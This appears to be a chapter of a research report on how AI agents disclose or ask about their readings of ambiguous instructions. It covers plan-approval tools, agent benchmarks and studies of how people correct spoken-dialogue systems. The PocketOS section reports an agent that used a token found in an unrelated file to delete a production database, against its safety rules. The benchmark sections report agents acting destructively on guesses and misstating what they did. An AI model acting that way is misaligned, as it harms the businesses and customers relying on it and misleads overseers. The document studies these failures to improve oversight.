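Several coding agents show the user a plan before they act. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, its agent Jules displays a description of what it intends to do, a list of steps and "any assumptions or setup steps". The user can revise the plan in a chat box or approve it. If the user navigates away, Jules approves the plan itself after a set time, which the guide doesn't specify.

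This design lets an attentive user end the pause early and keeps the work moving when nobody is there. But a user who has left the page is the least likely to see the assumptions before the timer runs out. Jules also collapses its steps, so users have to expand each one to read it in full. If the chosen reading of a term appears only inside a step, a user who skims the headings and clicks "approve" won't see it.

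Google later added another check for plans that no human has to approve. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines these plans before Jules runs any code, and reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. The second agent could notice that a plan to deploy to production doesn't fit the project's own instructions. But if nothing in the project settles the meaning of "deploy", it can't tell what the developer meant any better than Jules can. The 9.5% covers task failures in general, so it doesn't show how many misread terms the critic catches.

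According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, the company's coding agent, Devin, waits thirty seconds by default for feedback on its plan and then proceeds. Users can change the default, or click "Wait for my approval" to make Devin wait until they answer. Thirty seconds is enough for someone who has just typed the instruction and is watching the screen, but it is almost the same as no pause for a developer who checks every twenty minutes.

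Cognition has also tied the pause to Devin's own confidence. It announced in *Devin 2.1* (2025) that Devin would wait for approval when it was unsure of its plan, and would otherwise carry on and accept feedback along the way. Devin rates its confidence green, yellow or red, and asks clarifying questions when the rating isn't green. Cognition found that sessions rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to produce a change that the team accepted into its program. The ratings therefore help predict success in general, but they are less likely to help with "deploy", because an agent that hasn't noticed the word's second meaning has no reason to lower its rating.

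Plan modes can also miss a misread term. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a mode in which the company's coding agent explores the program, drafts a plan, and edits nothing until the user approves. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for "clear one-path changes". The developer would probably skip it for "Deploy the new version", which seems to her like a clear one-path change. The agent can also enter plan mode by itself if a task looks ambiguous, but this task may look just as clear to the agent. Even if she uses the mode, a step worded "Deploy the new version" repeats her term without showing how the agent read it.

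Specification templates give the developer more time to object. In GitHub's free toolkit Spec Kit, a coding agent writes a specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and finally the program. GitHub's *Spec Kit* explains that each phase produces a document for the next one, and GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* adds that work moves on only once the current phase has been validated. A developer who finds a wrong reading in the specification can correct it by changing a line, whereas one who finds it after the last phase may have to replace the program.

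A copy of the template in one user's project, notex.nvim's *Feature Specification*, also tells the agent to mark each unclear aspect with "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" and a specific question. The marker sits next to the requirement it concerns, so a reader can easily see the connection. It is a question rather than a notice, because the agent has not chosen a reading.

A community-made workflow published on skills.sh uses the same markers but turns some of them into notices. The agent must always ask about the limits of the task, security, privacy and changes that would break existing uses, and must ask about user experience where that is ambiguous. For matters such as error messages and the choice of technology, it makes an informed guess and documents it as an assumption. The target is at most three questions, and more than five markers is a sign that the specification needs work. Sorting gaps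 by topic is a sensible approximation to weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of a question, but an agent might file "archive the old error messages" under error messages and guess, although one meaning of "archive" could involve deleting records that the company has to keep. The agent should consider what a wrong guess would do before deciding not to ask.

### The PocketOS deletion

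On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies largely on an account by the founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was working in the staging environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume belonged to the production database.

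The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. In a post quoted in Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'*, Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, one command deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The latest usable backup was three months old, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, so on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a statement reproduced by Tom's Hardware.

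*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents handle underspecified operational instructions, attributes the deletion to an instruction that didn't enforce its intended scope. This explains at most part of it. Railway's Abdelwahab points out in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent chose to do that to fix something else. When Crane asked why, it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Live Science rightly warns against treating this reply as a confession, because a language model can produce a plausible apology without any insight into what it did. But if the reply is accurate, the agent had understood that this was a staging task and was wrong about what the volume contained.

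A notice about the instruction would have been useless in that case. If the agent had written "I'm taking this as a staging task", nobody would have objected, because that was correct. "After removing the staging volume, I'll renew the credential" would have been worse, because it presupposes that only staging used the volume, which was false. A useful notice would have been "I'm about to delete a storage volume to clear a login error. I'm assuming that only staging uses it, and I haven't checked." Even a reader who knew nothing about the volume could have objected, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

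Timing mattered as much as wording. If the agent had sent this notice and immediately deleted the volume, Crane would have had nine seconds to object. A thirty-second pause would have helped only if someone had been watching. Crane writes that he alerted Railway's management within ten minutes, so people were at work that afternoon, and a ten-minute pause might have been enough. That is far from certain, because people notice a dead service sooner than a message about a planned deletion.

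A notice would have been more likely to help if the agent had announced the deletion, then looked up which environments used the volume and copied the data elsewhere before deleting it. Someone might have objected in the meantime, and the lookup might have exposed the mistake even if nobody did. But the agent should have asked and waited for an answer before taking a step this destructive. Crane says that PocketOS had configured the agent with explicit safety rules, and it deleted the volume anyway, so a rule requiring a notice or a question might also have failed.

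Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. That would have forced the agent to involve a person. The request would still need to state what the volume was for, because someone who believed it held only staging data could type its name without hesitation.

A notice in the final report could not have prevented the loss of the live database, because Railway's programming interface, through which other programs give it commands, deleted volumes immediately. People who deleted a volume by hand in Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company had extended the same 48 hours to the programming interface, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. With that delay, Crane could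 have restored the database as soon as the service failed, even without a notice from the agent. But if the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opens for months, the 48 hours could pass before anyone missed it. A line in the final report, such as "I deleted one volume, which I assumed was unused", might then be the only thing that prompts someone to restore it in time.

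## How often agents disclose their readings

In most relevant experiments, agents given an unclear instruction usually either went ahead without mentioning that it was unclear, or acted in ways that the researchers didn't check for disclosure. Only one of the experiments below counted stated assumptions separately from silent guesses.

### Research agents and blurred terms

That count comes from Wen and colleagues, who gave their blurred questions to three deep research agents. Two of them, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi DeepResearch, are fairly small models trained specifically for deep research. The third was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which used the same search tools as DR Tulu. The agents' instructions did not mention that a question might be incomplete.

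A language model made the technical terms vague in 409 questions from three existing test sets, and the researchers checked its work. They sorted the agents' responses into Unaware (no sign of noticing that anything was missing), Assume (an answer based on a stated assumption) and Ask (a question instead of an answer).

GPT-5.4 mini did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on a sample of about 192 responses. The table gives the percentages for questions with blurred terms.

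| Agent | Test set | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.4 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.0 | 15.1 | 84.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 0.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 9.5 | 10.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.0 | 18.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 9.5 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
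| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 0.4 | 6.7 | 92.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.0 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 4.4 | 17.8 | 77.8 |

Unaware is the largest class in eight of the nine rows. The exception is DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench, which works out to 24 questions with a stated assumption and 21 without. Wen and colleagues also tested questions that lacked a scope (such as a period or a place), the user's preferences, or everything at once. Across all 36 combinations of agent, test set and missing information, Assume was more common than Unaware in only two.

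All three agents stated assumptions more than twice as often on DeepResearch Bench as on either of the other sets, so any single figure for how often agents disclose their readings would depend heavily on the questions asked. The figures are also upper limits on how often the agents told the principal about an assumption, because one that appeared only in an agent's reasoning could count as Assume.

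In eight of the nine comparisons, agents stated assumptions more often when a term was blurred than when the scope was missing. In the ninth, the rates were equal. The two groups contain different questions, so this is weak evidence that agents handle blurred terms better than missing scope. It is probably a poor guide to how often they disclose their reading of a word that sounds exact, like "deploy".

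When the question lacked all the needed details at once, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6% to 18.1% of runs, depending on the test set. The other two agents each asked in at most 2%.

"Unaware" may be too strong a name for some of the silent runs, because the class would include a model that recognised a second meaning but wrote nothing about it. Wen and colleagues adapted their classes from Su and Cardie's 2026 paper *Knowing but not showing*, which claims in its subtitle that language models "recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions". Whether a silent model recognised the second meaning matters to anyone trying to get more notices, because an instruction to state assumptions can only help if it did.

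The finished report gives the user little help in detecting a reading that the agent didn't disclose. Making the terms vaguer significantly lowered how well the answers met the user's needs in seven of the nine rows of results. But in the two test sets where the researchers could check citations, the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so checking the sources wouldn't expose the misreading.

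### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

For three of the four kinds of missing information, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from unaware runs, which seems to count against notices.

Wen and colleagues suggest that this is a selection effect. When an agent doesn't recognise that anything is missing, the gap may be small enough for it to guess correctly, whereas the gaps it does recognise may leave the user's meaning harder to guess.

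Two of their examples fit this explanation. One question was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and the blurred version mentioned only "a fungus". DR Tulu openly interpreted the question as covering "two closely related, evidence-rich systems" and wrote partly about the wrong kinds of fungus. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Another question was about using sodium hydroxide to improve zeolite for cleaning biogas. The blurred version mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", but the agent still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

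Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent answers 100 blurred questions. In 80 of them the meaning is easy to guess, and the answers lose 5 points on average. In the other 20 it is hard to guess, and the answers lose 30 points on average. The agent states an assumption in 15 of the hard cases and 5 of the easy ones. The answers with stated assumptions then lose about 24 points on average and the others lose less than 7, even though stating the assumptions changed none of the answers.

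The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the agents decided which answers came with a stated assumption. A better test would be to ask each question twice, once with an instruction to state assumptions and once without.

Nobody in the experiment could object, because each run ended with the agent's answer. The correction rate d was therefore zero by design, and a notice could not have done better than saying nothing. A real user who read about "two closely related" systems could have replied that she meant *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and the agent could have tried again. The poor scores therefore don't show that notices fail when users can reply.

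They may still be a reason to ask more often. Wen and colleagues suggest that when an agent recognises an ambiguity, asking may be more appropriate than acting on an assumption. This agrees with the thresholds worked out earlier.

### Coding agents that guess

A wrong reading leads a research agent to produce an unhelpful report, but it may lead a coding agent to delete something. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on UnderSpecBench, which contains 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The tasks include deleting stale branches and rolling back a release on staging.

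Each instruction had 32 versions, for 2,208 in all. The versions combined four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of possible damage. At the vaguest level, an instruction might refer to the target only as "the old one". The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across versions, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

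The agents worked without anyone approving their actions. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded a boundary violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than necessary.

According to the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. As explained in the introduction, that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The table lists both rates, with the rate for runs in which the agent acted in the last column.

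| Coding agent and model | Asked | Acted | Violated a boundary | Violations per 100 runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8 | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 |

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. It completed the most tasks safely (36.8%) and also violated the most boundaries, because it acted so often. Haiku 4.5 asked in around 40% of runs and violated far fewer boundaries overall, but when it did act, it was no less likely than DeepSeek-v4 to violate one.

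Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but the scale of the possible damage made little difference. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 42.0% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 47.1% when it could spread to shared or live systems. Across all five configurations, agents acted in 65.5% of the low-damage runs and 64.0% of the high-damage ones.

This is a serious weakness, because an agent should need less doubt to ask when the possible damage is greater. If moving from a test system to a live one makes the loss ten times larger, the agent should ask at a tenth of the doubt. Ji and colleagues think agents ask about targets because a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as "Which branch?", whereas danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

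When the instruction left the target most uncertain, agents should mostly have asked, even if they would otherwise have disclosed every guess. In those cases, agents affected a wrong target in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 9.6% when the instruction named the target in full. With the figures used earlier for the developer, asking is better than acting and disclosing the guess once the chance of error passes about 23%, even if she catches eight in ten wrong readings.

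Ji and colleagues' scoring doesn't record whether agents disclosed their readings while acting. A language model sorted the final messages, but only for runs in which the agent hadn't acted. If an agent wrote "I'm taking 'the stale config' to mean the March file" and then deleted the wrong file, it would score the same as an agent that deleted the file silently. That is a fair way to measure damage when nobody is there to object, but it means the violations can't be divided into silent guesses and disclosed ones.

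Some runs in which the agent takes no action may still contain useful disclosures. Ji and colleagues use the label "Defer" for runs in which the agent only analysed the task, made a plan or did a dry run, listing the changes it would make without making them. They treat this as a silent failure, because the agent neither finishes nor asks. But a dry run that names the three branches the agent would delete gives the principal something specific to object to. Codex-5.1-mini deferred in 25.7% of runs with OpenCode and 18.6% with its developer's own Codex program, where it asked three times as often.

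The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. If they are right, a similar tool for stating assumptions might lead the same model to state them more often.

### Restrictions that nobody mentioned

Agents may also misjudge what they are allowed to do. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks by making the goal, context or restrictions ambiguous or missing. It tested five models with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs, including repeats.

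When the instructions left out a restriction, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than the 77.0% they finished with complete instructions. But they complied with the missing restriction in only 4.7% of runs, and they never did both in the same run. Nobody can expect an agent to obey a rule it has never seen, but it could have stated what it thought was permitted, so that a person who knew the rule could object.

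The ambiguous restrictions are closer to the problem of technical terms. One scheduling task prohibited the use of "clearly secret" material but described tools for reading stored profiles as resources for the job, so the agent had to decide whether a profile was clearly secret. Across all tasks with ambiguous restrictions, agents finished 72.3% of them, but finished and complied with the restriction in only 33.7%.

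Huang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely seek clarification when restrictions are unclear. Their published estimates imply that agents asked in about 4% of runs with a missing restriction, if the runs in which they asked involved tasks of average difficulty. To estimate the value of asking, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instructions. No run with a missing restriction had succeeded before this replacement, so the estimated gain of 3.2 percentage points must come entirely from the replaced runs. The average success rate with complete instructions was 76.5%, and 3.2/76.5 is about 4%. The same calculation for missing goals gives at least 31%.

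These results fit the pattern that Ji and colleagues found. An agent often asks when it doesn't know what to produce, because it can't easily continue, but when the goal is clear and a restriction is unclear, it can and usually does finish the job.

Huang and colleagues counted only explicit requests for information or permission, and nobody answered the requests. An agent that wrote "I'm treating the stored profile as permitted" and carried on would count as not having asked. So AM-Bench can't show how often agents gave notice either.

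### Benchmarks that reward only questions

In *ClarEval*, Li and colleagues told all eleven coding agents to seek clarification and scored their questions. The agents' first replies covered 77% to 87% of the points the researchers considered essential. This suggests that agents can find many gaps when told to look, so habit or instructions may partly explain their silence in other tests. The comparison is rough because ClarEval's problems are short and artificially vague.

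ClarEval gives no credit for a notice. If a request omits the order in which a program should sort a list, an agent scores a point for asking "Ascending or descending?" but nothing for writing "I'm sorting in descending order, so tell me if you want the reverse," although a user could correct the notice just as easily. ClarEval also measures the average number of turns an agent needs to settle each missing detail, which ranges from 1.5 to 2.4. A correct notice could settle a detail without a reply, but the formula counts only details that the agent resolved by asking.

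Other benchmarks have the same gap. Huang and colleagues compare AM-Bench with eight related benchmarks, including LHAW, which gives agents a tool for asking the user. They distinguish four ways of evaluating clarification: including it in a scoring rubric, counting the agent's requests, letting a user respond, and estimating how much an answer would have helped. They have no category for an agent that states its reading and continues.

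Guo and Wolfe's public tests of OpenAI's models probably cover the rule on assumptions and questions. But the tests have 596 prompts for 225 focus areas, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to give a reliable rate for any single rule.

If a benchmark scores a notice as a silent guess, a developer who wants a better score has a reason to make the agent ask more, but not to make it disclose more. Adding a class for notices wouldn't be difficult. Researchers already use language models to sort final messages, and the same models could look for a stated reading in messages sent before or during the action. Researchers would need to exclude private reasoning and record when each message was sent.

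### Whether agents act on the readings they state

A notice is misleading if the agent states one reading and acts on another. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on how often this could happen. It uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000.

A coding agent first questions a simulated client, a language model with access to the full requirements. The agent can propose an interpretation, and the client confirms or corrects it. Because the agent waits for the reply, its proposal is a clarifying question. The client answers every message, which a busy developer may not do.

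Even this client drafted about 300 wrong replies, roughly 7% of the 4,418 that a second language model checked. The checker sent 561 drafts back for revision, including these, and got most of the wrong ones corrected before the coding agent saw them. A person answering from memory would not have such a checker.

Asking the client questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate from 6% of the jobs to 49%. It completed 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. But the agents stopped asking early, when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents had to infer the rest from the supplied files or guess, and the researchers didn't score whether they admitted this when they delivered the software.

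After the conversation, Li and colleagues started two separate runs from the same point. In one, the agent wrote the software, and in the other, it answered questions about 512 requirements, such as which inputs the program should reject. They could then compare what the agent said about each requirement with what its software did.

Agents' explanations of the requirements usually matched their software. Across nine models, agents explained 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements correctly but produced software that failed the tests for them. Among only the requirements that agents explained correctly, 9% to 14% failed.

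In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for badly formed historical data but accept a valid, empty history. But the program it wrote first converted its input to a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one that the program then accepted. A client who had read only the explanation would have had no reason to object.

The researchers' automated judge marked 19 answers from GPT-6 Astra, the model that completed the most jobs, as incorrect, but the model's software passed the tests for 13 of the requirements those answers covered. If a client had objected to all 19 answers, most of the objections would have concerned software that already worked correctly.

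These figures show that a correct statement of the requirement doesn't guarantee a correct result. They don't give the rate at which agents misreport a reading they have adopted, because the answers and the software came from separate runs, and the agent may have settled on different readings in each. It may also have had the right reading and made a programming error, as seems to have happened with the empty input.

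The same thing could happen to the developer. Suppose her agent writes "I'm installing this on production", as she wanted, but runs a script that installs on staging by default. The notice does harm by reassuring her. If one in ten of the agent's wrong installations came with a notice like this, she could object only to the other nine. If she caught 80% of those, the correction rate would be 0.72, and the average loss from using notices would rise from 13.3 minutes to about 18.

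The agent can reduce this risk by taking the environment's name from the command it is about to run and then checking where the program was installed. Similarly, Li and colleagues recommend that agents working on software turn each clarified requirement into a concrete check.

### Training agents to disclose

Developers could also train agents to disclose more, but training methods can have the same blind spot as benchmarks. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that teaches an agent when a question is worth asking. The agent is run several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs it first asks a particular question and gets an answer, while in others it continues as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference between the average results of the two sets of runs. A small separate model learns to predict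 this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is positive.

Rewarding an agent for learning what helps it choose is more useful than rewarding it for everything it learns. In one example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle it. By the same test, an agent would not need to state how it read a term if every plausible reading led to the same action.

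CLEAT compares asking with carrying on. It has no option for stating a reading and carrying on, and stating the reading would earn no reward unless the simulated user could object. Trainers would therefore have to decide how often that user catches a mistake. If the user always objects to mistakes, the agent will learn to rely on stating its reading even where a real person would miss the statement, and if the user never objects, the agent will learn that stating its reading is useless. A realistic rate has to come from experiments with people.

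## Whether people correct a wrong reading stated to them

Around 2000, telephone systems that gave out train times or booked flights by voice often misheard callers, so researchers studied what callers did when the system repeated the mistake back to them. Their recordings are still some of the best evidence on d, the correction rate. In the developer's case, a notice does better than a question only if d exceeds about 0.52.

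### Why carrying on counts as acceptance

In 1989, Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer described how a speaker and a listener make sure that the listener has understood. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and both can then treat it as common ground. They need only enough evidence for their current purposes.

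According to *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue systems, Clark and Schaefer listed five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener keeps paying attention.
2. The listener makes a relevant next contribution, such as answering a question.
3. The listener acknowledges the message with "uh huh" or "I see".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for example with a paraphrase.
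5. The listener repeats some or all of the speaker's words.

David Traum later pointed out that a paraphrase may be stronger evidence than a repetition, because the listener has to process the content to produce it. This is another reason for a notice to reword the disputed term instead of repeating it.

In Clark and Schaefer's terms, a notice is the agent's evidence of how it understood the developer's instruction, and also a new presentation for her to accept. If the stated reading is wrong, she would naturally object in her next message. If she writes "Now update the release notes" instead, she has made a relevant next contribution, and the agent can reasonably treat the reading as accepted.

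Traum also saw a difficulty in the theory. If every acceptance is itself a presentation that needs positive evidence, the two people can never stop confirming. Clark answered that each acceptance needs less evidence than the one before, but it isn't clear when no more is needed. The thesis chapter proposes a compromise in which people sometimes require positive evidence and sometimes only a lack of protest, depending on how uncertain they are, how bad a misunderstanding would be, and how much effort the evidence takes. For example, a travel agent should repeat "Paris" before booking the ticket, but a caller needn't repeat the travel agent's name.

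Silence still differs from carrying on, because a developer who sends the next instruction has probably at least looked at the conversation. A developer who sends nothing may be away from her desk, so her silence isn't even the weakest kind of evidence on the list.

### Wrong stations on the telephone

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. Twenty people each made three enquiries with each system. One system mostly used implicit confirmation, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" The other used only explicit confirmation, as in "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?"

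The researchers analysed 443 confirmations and the callers' replies. In 145 of these, the system had misheard something or wrongly assumed something by default, such as that the caller wanted to travel that day. The table shows how callers replied to those 145.

| Reply to a wrong confirmation | Explicit (116) | Implicit (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Contained "no" or similar | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Contained "yes" or similar | 6.1% | 0% |
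| Corrected the information | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| No words at all | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Average length in words | 3.4 | 7.1 |

At first sight, implicit confirmation does better, with corrections in 92.3% of replies. But someone who hears "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" can object with a bare "no", which corrects nothing. The 72.6% therefore understates how often callers objected to explicit confirmations. (Some of those who said "yes" were also objecting, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel", which is a different station.)

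The 92.3% also overstates d, because it excludes every case in which the caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. Krahmer and colleagues wanted a clear picture of how people signal trouble, so they left out 44 further exchanges, including these cases, interruptions and unrelated questions.

The published percentages still give a rough range for the correction rate. They fit 29 wrong implicit confirmations in which three callers said nothing and 24 of the other 26 made a correction, or 83% of the 29. If the missing 44 were split between explicit and implicit confirmations like the rest, about 12 were implicit. Even if callers accepted an error in all 12, they corrected 24 of 41, or 59%. In the worst case, all 44 were wrong implicit confirmations that nobody corrected, and the rate is 33%. The rate seems most likely to be between 59% and 83%, which would favour a notice over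 a question in the developer's case, though not by much at the lower end.

Correcting an implicit confirmation took callers more effort. *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, an earlier paper on the same calls by Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, explains that a caller who hears "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" has to make clear that she is rejecting the station the question takes for granted, not answering the question about time. After a wrong implicit confirmation, callers used more than twice as many words as after a correct one, and often put them in an unusual order. This supports the earlier advice to state a reading in its own clause.

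Wrong default assumptions are the errors in these calls most like a misread term. The systems had no information about the date and assumed one, much as an agent assumes what "staging" means. Krahmer and colleagues found no significant difference between callers' reactions to these assumptions and to misheard words. There were too few errors to rule out a moderate difference, but the data contain no evidence that people let assumptions pass more easily.

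### Objections that don't work

One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked about Winsum, then Utrecht, then Zutphen, while the caller kept repeating "Reuver". If every objection counts as a correction, this caller's correction rate was close to perfect, but the system got the destination wrong every time. The earlier formulas assume that a timely objection fixes the error, so an objection that the agent misunderstands shouldn't count towards d.

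*Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* (Shin, Narayanan and colleagues, 2002) studied what happened after callers discovered an error. According to *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs* (Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff), the study used 161 of 664 calls from an American evaluation in 2000, in which 72 paid users tried to arrange trips with nine systems. Callers who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to get the conversation back on track than those who discovered it in other ways, such as through an explicit confirmation or a request to repeat, and they took longer when they did succeed.

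This comparison shows that r, the loss when somebody objects in time, can depend on how the system presented its reading. It doesn't show that callers overlooked errors in implicit confirmations, because Shin and colleagues examined errors that callers had already discovered. The comparison may partly reflect differences between the nine systems, since a system that favoured implicit confirmation could have been worse at understanding corrections for other reasons.

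*Error Handling in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Stoyanchev, 2012), a set of lecture slides that summarises the study, gives an overall recovery rate of 78%. If callers objected to 80% of wrong readings and 78% of those objections succeeded, only 62% of wrong readings would be corrected. The 78% may itself be too high, because some callers recovered by changing their travel plans. They were paid to book imaginary trips, so they could accept Austin instead of Boston, which a real traveller couldn't do. Callers who recovered tended to rephrase more and contradict the system less than those who didn't.

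People's preferences also depend on whether anything has gone wrong. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) compared explicit and implicit confirmation with a single confirmation at the end. Users preferred the single confirmation when the conversation had no errors and explicit confirmation when it had some. A designer who surveyed only users whose conversations had no errors would probably conclude that the system should confirm less.

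A student experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of Grounding Strategies for Conversational Agents* (Zou, 2020), tested a form closer to a notice. It compared a system that said "OK, Wednesday" before its next question with one that included the day in the question. On average, participants rated "OK, Wednesday" as more natural and easier, but the sample was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the system repeated the wrong thing, participants hesitated, repeated themselves, pointed out the mistake or supplied the correction. A system that detects only the word "no" would miss at least the hesitation and repetition.

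### Guessing the category of an unknown word

*Lexical Acquisition through Implicit Confirmations over Multiple Dialogues* (Ono, Takeda and colleagues, 2017) studies a problem much closer to that of how to read a technical term. The researchers were building a Japanese chatbot about food, which would often meet dishes it didn't know. It could guess a new word's category and ask "Is nasi goreng Indonesian?", but asking such questions repeatedly soon becomes tiresome. They wanted the chatbot to keep chatting as if its guess were right and work out from the user's reply whether it was.

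The researchers recruited 100 people online and gave each of them 20 food terms. Participants wrote a sentence using each term, received a reply that implied a category for it, and answered that reply. The category was right for ten terms and wrong for the other ten. The reply about "sangria", for example, implied that the drink was a Western-style sweet by mentioning the rich taste of such sweets. After excluding two careless participants and four blank answers, the researchers had 1,956 answers, half of them to replies that implied a wrong category.

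They then trained a program to judge from each answer whether the guess had been right. When it looked only for affirming and negating expressions, it was correct 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. This is probably because people seem to have used an affirming expression in about 33% of answers to right guesses and 22% of answers to wrong ones, so a "yes" was weak evidence that the guess was right. Someone might say "yes" to a wrong guess because they agree with part of it, for example that sweets have a rich taste, without agreeing that sangria is a sweet.

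The program did better when it also used the context, such as whether the person repeated the original term or named a different category. In one example, the person answers the remark about sweets with "I am talking about the alcoholic beverage." With all eleven cues, the program classified 72% of answers correctly. It classified 313 of the 978 wrong guesses as right, and 236 of the 978 right guesses as wrong.

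The 72% measures how well a program could interpret the answers, including those in which nobody objected, so it is not a correction rate. It is also a poor guide to how people would respond to a clearly worded notice. The chatbot never told anyone that it took sangria to be a sweet, so participants had to infer this from an odd change of subject. They also had no reason to care, since a wrong category would do them no harm. The experiment mostly shows that an agent can learn little from agreement when it has only implied its reading.

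An agent can still use the same kind of indirect evidence. Suppose it tells the developer that it is installing the new version on staging, and she replies, "Great, I'll let the customer know it's live." She has agreed in words, but her plan makes sense only if the new version is on production. The agent should point this out before she writes to the customer.

Ono and colleagues also combined answers from several people who had received the same guess. Accuracy improved most over the first five answers and little after ten. The program needed at least five answers to confirm a category with near certainty, and five were enough for only 17.5% of the right categories. These figures come from only 20 terms, so they might be quite different with another set.

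Pooling answers suits sangria because the drink is for everyone, but it would be riskier for "deploy". If nine teams accept "staging" as the reading and the tenth means production, the agent would grow more confident with each acceptance and be wrong for the tenth. Within one team, though, past reactions to the same reading could be very informative.

### Readbacks and auditors' letters

When an air traffic controller clears a pilot to an altitude, the pilot reads it back, and the controller has to listen and correct any mistake. The controller is in the principal's position and the pilot in the agent's. A controller who misses a wrong readback makes what aviation researchers call a hearback error, and the pilot may then fly to the wrong altitude, believing the controller approved it.

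Readbacks work well for numbers because the controller only has to compare what she said with what she heard. For a term like "deploy", the developer needs a paraphrase, which is harder to check because she has to compare meanings. She also has no professional duty to pay attention to every message, so even a reliable figure for how often controllers correct wrong readbacks would probably be too high for her.

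Auditors have a closer equivalent to the notice. To check a company's accounts, an auditor may write to its customers and state how much each owes. A positive confirmation asks the customer to reply in every case, while a negative confirmation asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees. Under the US auditing standard AS 2310, in the version for fiscal years ending from June 2025, negative confirmations alone do not give sufficient evidence, so an auditor may use them only to supplement other tests.

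A customer who doesn't reply may have checked the figure and agreed, thrown the letter away, or never received it. If the letter understates the debt, the customer may also see the error and prefer not to mention it.

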